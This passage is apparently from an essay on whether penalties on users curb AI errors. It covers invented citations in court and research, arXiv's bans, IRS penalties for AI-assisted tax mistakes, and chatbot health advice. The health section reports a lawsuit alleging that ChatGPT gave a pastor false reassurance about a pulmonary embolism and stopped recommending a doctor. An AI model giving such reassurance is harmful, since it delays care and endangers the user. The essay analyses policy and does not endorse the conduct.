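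An indemnity would require the deployer to cover a user's losses from its product's errors. Suppose an app makes an error in 10% of documents, courts catch half of the errors, and each one they catch costs the user $1,500 in fines and the opponent's fees. The indemnity would cost the app 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,500 = $75 per document. At an error rate of 1%, it would cost $7.50. An app that charges $20 a month and drafts one document for each user could afford $7.50 but not $75, so the indemnity would give it a strong reason to improve. Opponents would also get paid when the user had no money.

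As with developer liability, some users might check less. The firm could limit this by covering only users who had opened the linked cases, which the app can record automatically. Judges might still object to a company paying a fine they had imposed to punish the filer.

A small deployer might itself be unable to pay damages, which would make its indemnity worth little, so the law could require it to carry insurance. Shavell worried that insurers can't see how careful people are, but that is less of a problem here because an insurer could test an app on a thousand sample requests before setting its premium.

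## Does the argument hold outside the courts?

Many people who submit AI errors to a court never file again, but researchers publish for decades and taxpayers file every year. If penalties fail in court mainly because people don't return, penalties should work much better in research and tax. Health advice is a harder case because nobody penalises a person for following a chatbot's bad advice about a symptom, and one mistake can do permanent damage.

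### Research publishing

Most researchers expect to publish again, and employers and funders judge them by their earlier papers. If these incentives were enough to make people careful, invented references would be very rare in research.

Invented references are a small share of all references, but they are numerous. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. Some real references never match a database, so the team measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The team estimated that there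 were 146,932 invented references across all four collections in 2025.

An audit published in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers for individual fake references. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), one in 2,828 papers contained at least one fake in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit found 4,046 fake references over those three years, about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive in August 2025 alone. It probably missed many, because it verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which many invented references presumably lack.

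The people responsible for invented references are often newcomers. Before 2023, last-listed authors on arXiv papers with such references had published 62.1% fewer papers than those on comparable papers, but by 2025 that gap had largely closed. Unlike the tenant with one eviction case, these authors have many later papers in which to apply a lesson.

Experts make the same mistake. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its contributors know better than almost anyone that models make things up. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), Topaz told 林 that he once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked every citation because he knew the risk. The journal's editor still found a fake one that the chatbot had added.

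Invented references have also appeared at other conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers coming from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Nobody seems to have published a count of the penalties conferences have imposed.

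### What servers and journals did about it

For a long time an author who cited an invented paper ran little risk. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of such references remained in the journal version.

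Suppose an author takes $100 worth of time to check a reference list and thinks there is a 10% chance that it contains a fake. If the chance of being caught is 1.6%, checking is worthwhile only when the penalty hurts as much as losing $62,500. (The first two numbers are invented, and some corrections will have come after the audit.)

In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty that might hurt that much. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes an immediate one-year ban where there is "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. CERN Courier (2026) adds that arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they consented to the submission. After the ban, arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from them, typically for three papers. Joint responsibility gives co-authors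 a reason to check each other's references, and Zhao and colleagues had already found fewer invented references in papers by larger teams.

A ban can penalize an author who has no money, so it avoids the judgment-proof problem. But it has no effect on someone who never planned to submit again, so a similar ban would do little about one-shot litigants.

Some journals go further. The Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* announced in October that it will retract published papers that contain fabricated references and refuse submissions from all their authors for three to five years, or permanently (岳, 2026, *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*). It may also inform the authors' employers and funders. The journal counts a real reference as fabricated if it doesn't contain what the paper attributes to it.

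Editors disagree about whether one fabricated reference should be enough to retract a paper. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes an argument by Bauchner and Rivara that retraction might make authors check their references more closely. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, as in one where 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Topaz's rule is fairer to an author with one stray reference. Because so few of these papers are corrected, finding more fabricated references would probably deter authors more than retracting every paper that has one.

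It is too early to say whether any of this reduced errors. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and the *Lancet* audit's in February 2026, both before arXiv's ban. Any fall since then could also be due to better models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent any. As with courts, comparing arXiv with a preprint server that has no ban would help separate the two explanations.

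Meanwhile arXiv has added rules that restrict submissions up front. Gault (2026) reports that since January new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, and that in October arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the volunteer moderators couldn't keep up. The total still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The rise isn't surprising, because the cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers a month.

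Both rules apply to newcomers before their first paper appears, which a ban can't do. Courts could hardly copy them, because a preprint server can turn away an author who has no sponsor, but a tenant who has to answer an eviction notice needs to be able to file.

### Tax filing

American taxpayers file every year, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can automatically check part of what they report because employers and banks send it figures for wages and interest. If a chatbot leads someone to leave out a salary, the IRS will very probably notice. It is much less likely to notice a wrong deduction for an expense that no third party reports.

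The penalty is usually 20% of the underpaid tax, plus interest, according to GOBankingRates' *4 AI-Generated Tax Errors To Keep an Eye Out for*. The article's example of a $300 penalty for wrongly deducting $1,500 applies the 20% to the deduction instead of the tax. At a tax rate of 22%, the underpayment would be $330 and the penalty $66. If the IRS examined 1% of such deductions, the expected penalty would be 66 cents. If the $330 underpayment came from unreported wages instead, the expected penalty would be close to the full $66.

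Some AI errors cost taxpayers money but never lead to a penalty. RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot may never mention a credit the user didn't know to ask about. The user then pays too much tax and probably never finds out, however many returns they file.

A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) lists an honest misunderstanding of fact or law, an isolated arithmetic error, and reliance on a qualified adviser. Software has been a weaker excuse. In *Bunney v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court held that the tax program TurboTax is only as good as the information entered. In a later case, the court rejected the IRS's view that a software malfunction can never be reasonable cause, but gave no relief from the penalty.

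Relying on a chatbot also seems unlikely to excuse a taxpayer's mistake. The IRS tells people to verify AI answers and not to rely on them for complex questions, and the tax lawyer Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, writes that using AI for research won't get a penalty waived. A taxpayer may therefore be excused for relying on an accountant's wrong answer but not for relying on the same answer from ChatGPT.

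That makes some sense, because an accountant prepares many returns and has a professional duty to check. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use* describes 2026 guidelines that require tax practitioners to independently verify AI output before relying on it in written advice. If the system's logic is opaque, relying on it may itself be unreasonable. Gray Reed left open whether a client still has an excuse when the accountant relied on AI. According to Bloomberg Government's opinion article *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026), software companies have less to lose because they pass liability for AI errors on to their customers.

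Despite the warnings, 46% of Americans in a 2026 survey cited by Quartz said they trusted AI for tax advice, and 21% planned to use it to help with that year's taxes.

Researchers have measured how often models make errors on tax returns, but apparently not how often the returns people file with their help contain errors. Fox News quotes a study in which leading models correctly calculated fewer than a third of a set of simplified federal returns. The study is from the 2026 filing season or earlier, so today's models probably do better. It also tested models working alone, while many taxpayers use a chatbot for questions and ordinary software for the arithmetic.

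The argument about one-shot players is weakest for tax. Nearly everyone will file another return, and the IRS can deduct what they owe from a later refund, so even people with few savings often end up paying. But the long gap between returns may still limit what people learn from a penalty. The effect of a credit card late fee had almost vanished after a year, and a penalty notice can arrive after the person has already filed the next return.

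### Health advice

Someone who acts on a chatbot's bad medical advice suffers the harm personally. They have no opponent looking for mistakes and no judge to explain what went wrong.

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in July 2026 illustrates the possible harm, although its claims are so far only allegations. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, asked ChatGPT about his dizzy spells. According to *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026), the chatbot over time stopped recommending a doctor, told him his symptoms were "not something dangerous" and appealed to his faith. He spent weeks in a recliner before going to hospital in July 2025 with a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The suit is reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice (The Next Web, *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical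 advice*).

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). Winters's lawyer said that a physician who gave the same advice would be guilty of malpractice. Winters claims a physical injury, so he avoids the economic-loss rule that obstructs claims over fake citations. Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI also alleges dangerous medical advice, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) notes.

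The danger Winters was in gave him as strong a reason to see a doctor as any fine could have. If a $200 visit would prevent a harm that the patient values avoiding at $1 million, the visit is worthwhile when the patient puts the risk above 1 in 5,000. Someone who believes a chatbot's reassurance may put the risk lower and stay at home. The litigant who thinks a draft has a 1% chance of an error has the same problem, but the patient stays at home even though the consequences are already as severe as they could be.

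Most people who ask chatbots about their health are repeat users, but they may still learn the wrong thing. Minor symptoms usually pass whatever anyone does, so false reassurance tends to look correct afterwards. Each harmless episode can make the next answer more convincing, and users may not discover the error until they have a serious condition, such as an embolism.

The developer is much better placed to learn. It can run long test conversations in which a simulated user describes the symptoms of an embolism, and see whether the model keeps telling the user to get help. It would also have to test for unnecessary referrals, because a chatbot that sends everyone to a doctor is little use to people who can't easily see one.

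### When penalties on users can work

The table compares the four settings on the features that a penalty depends on.

| Setting | Do people return? | Will someone detect the error? | Do people know the risk? | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Lawyers do; many self-represented people don't | Often unknown, but opponents have a reason to look | Most lawyers now; many laypeople don't | Lawyers usually; some laypeople can't |
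| Research publishing | Mostly | Rarely, on the figures up to early 2026 | Mostly | A ban needs no money |
| Tax filing | Every year | Very likely for wages, unlikely for deductions | Many don't | Often, partly through later refunds |
| Health advice | Often, if the harm isn't permanent | Often only after harm | Many don't | No penalty to pay |

In any field, penalties on users need a reasonable chance of detection to work. Researchers are repeat players with a lot to lose, and most know the risk, but invented references still multiplied while almost nobody was looking for them.

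Return visits and awareness can partly replace each other. A person who knows the risk can take care the first time, and a person who doesn't can learn from a penalty and take care the next time. A self-represented litigant with one case and no idea that chatbots invent citations can do neither. Ability to pay matters less if the authority can impose a penalty other than a fine, such as a ban or the loss of a case.

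Of the errors discussed here, unreported wages on a tax return come closest to meeting every condition. A fake citation in a lawyer's brief meets most of them.
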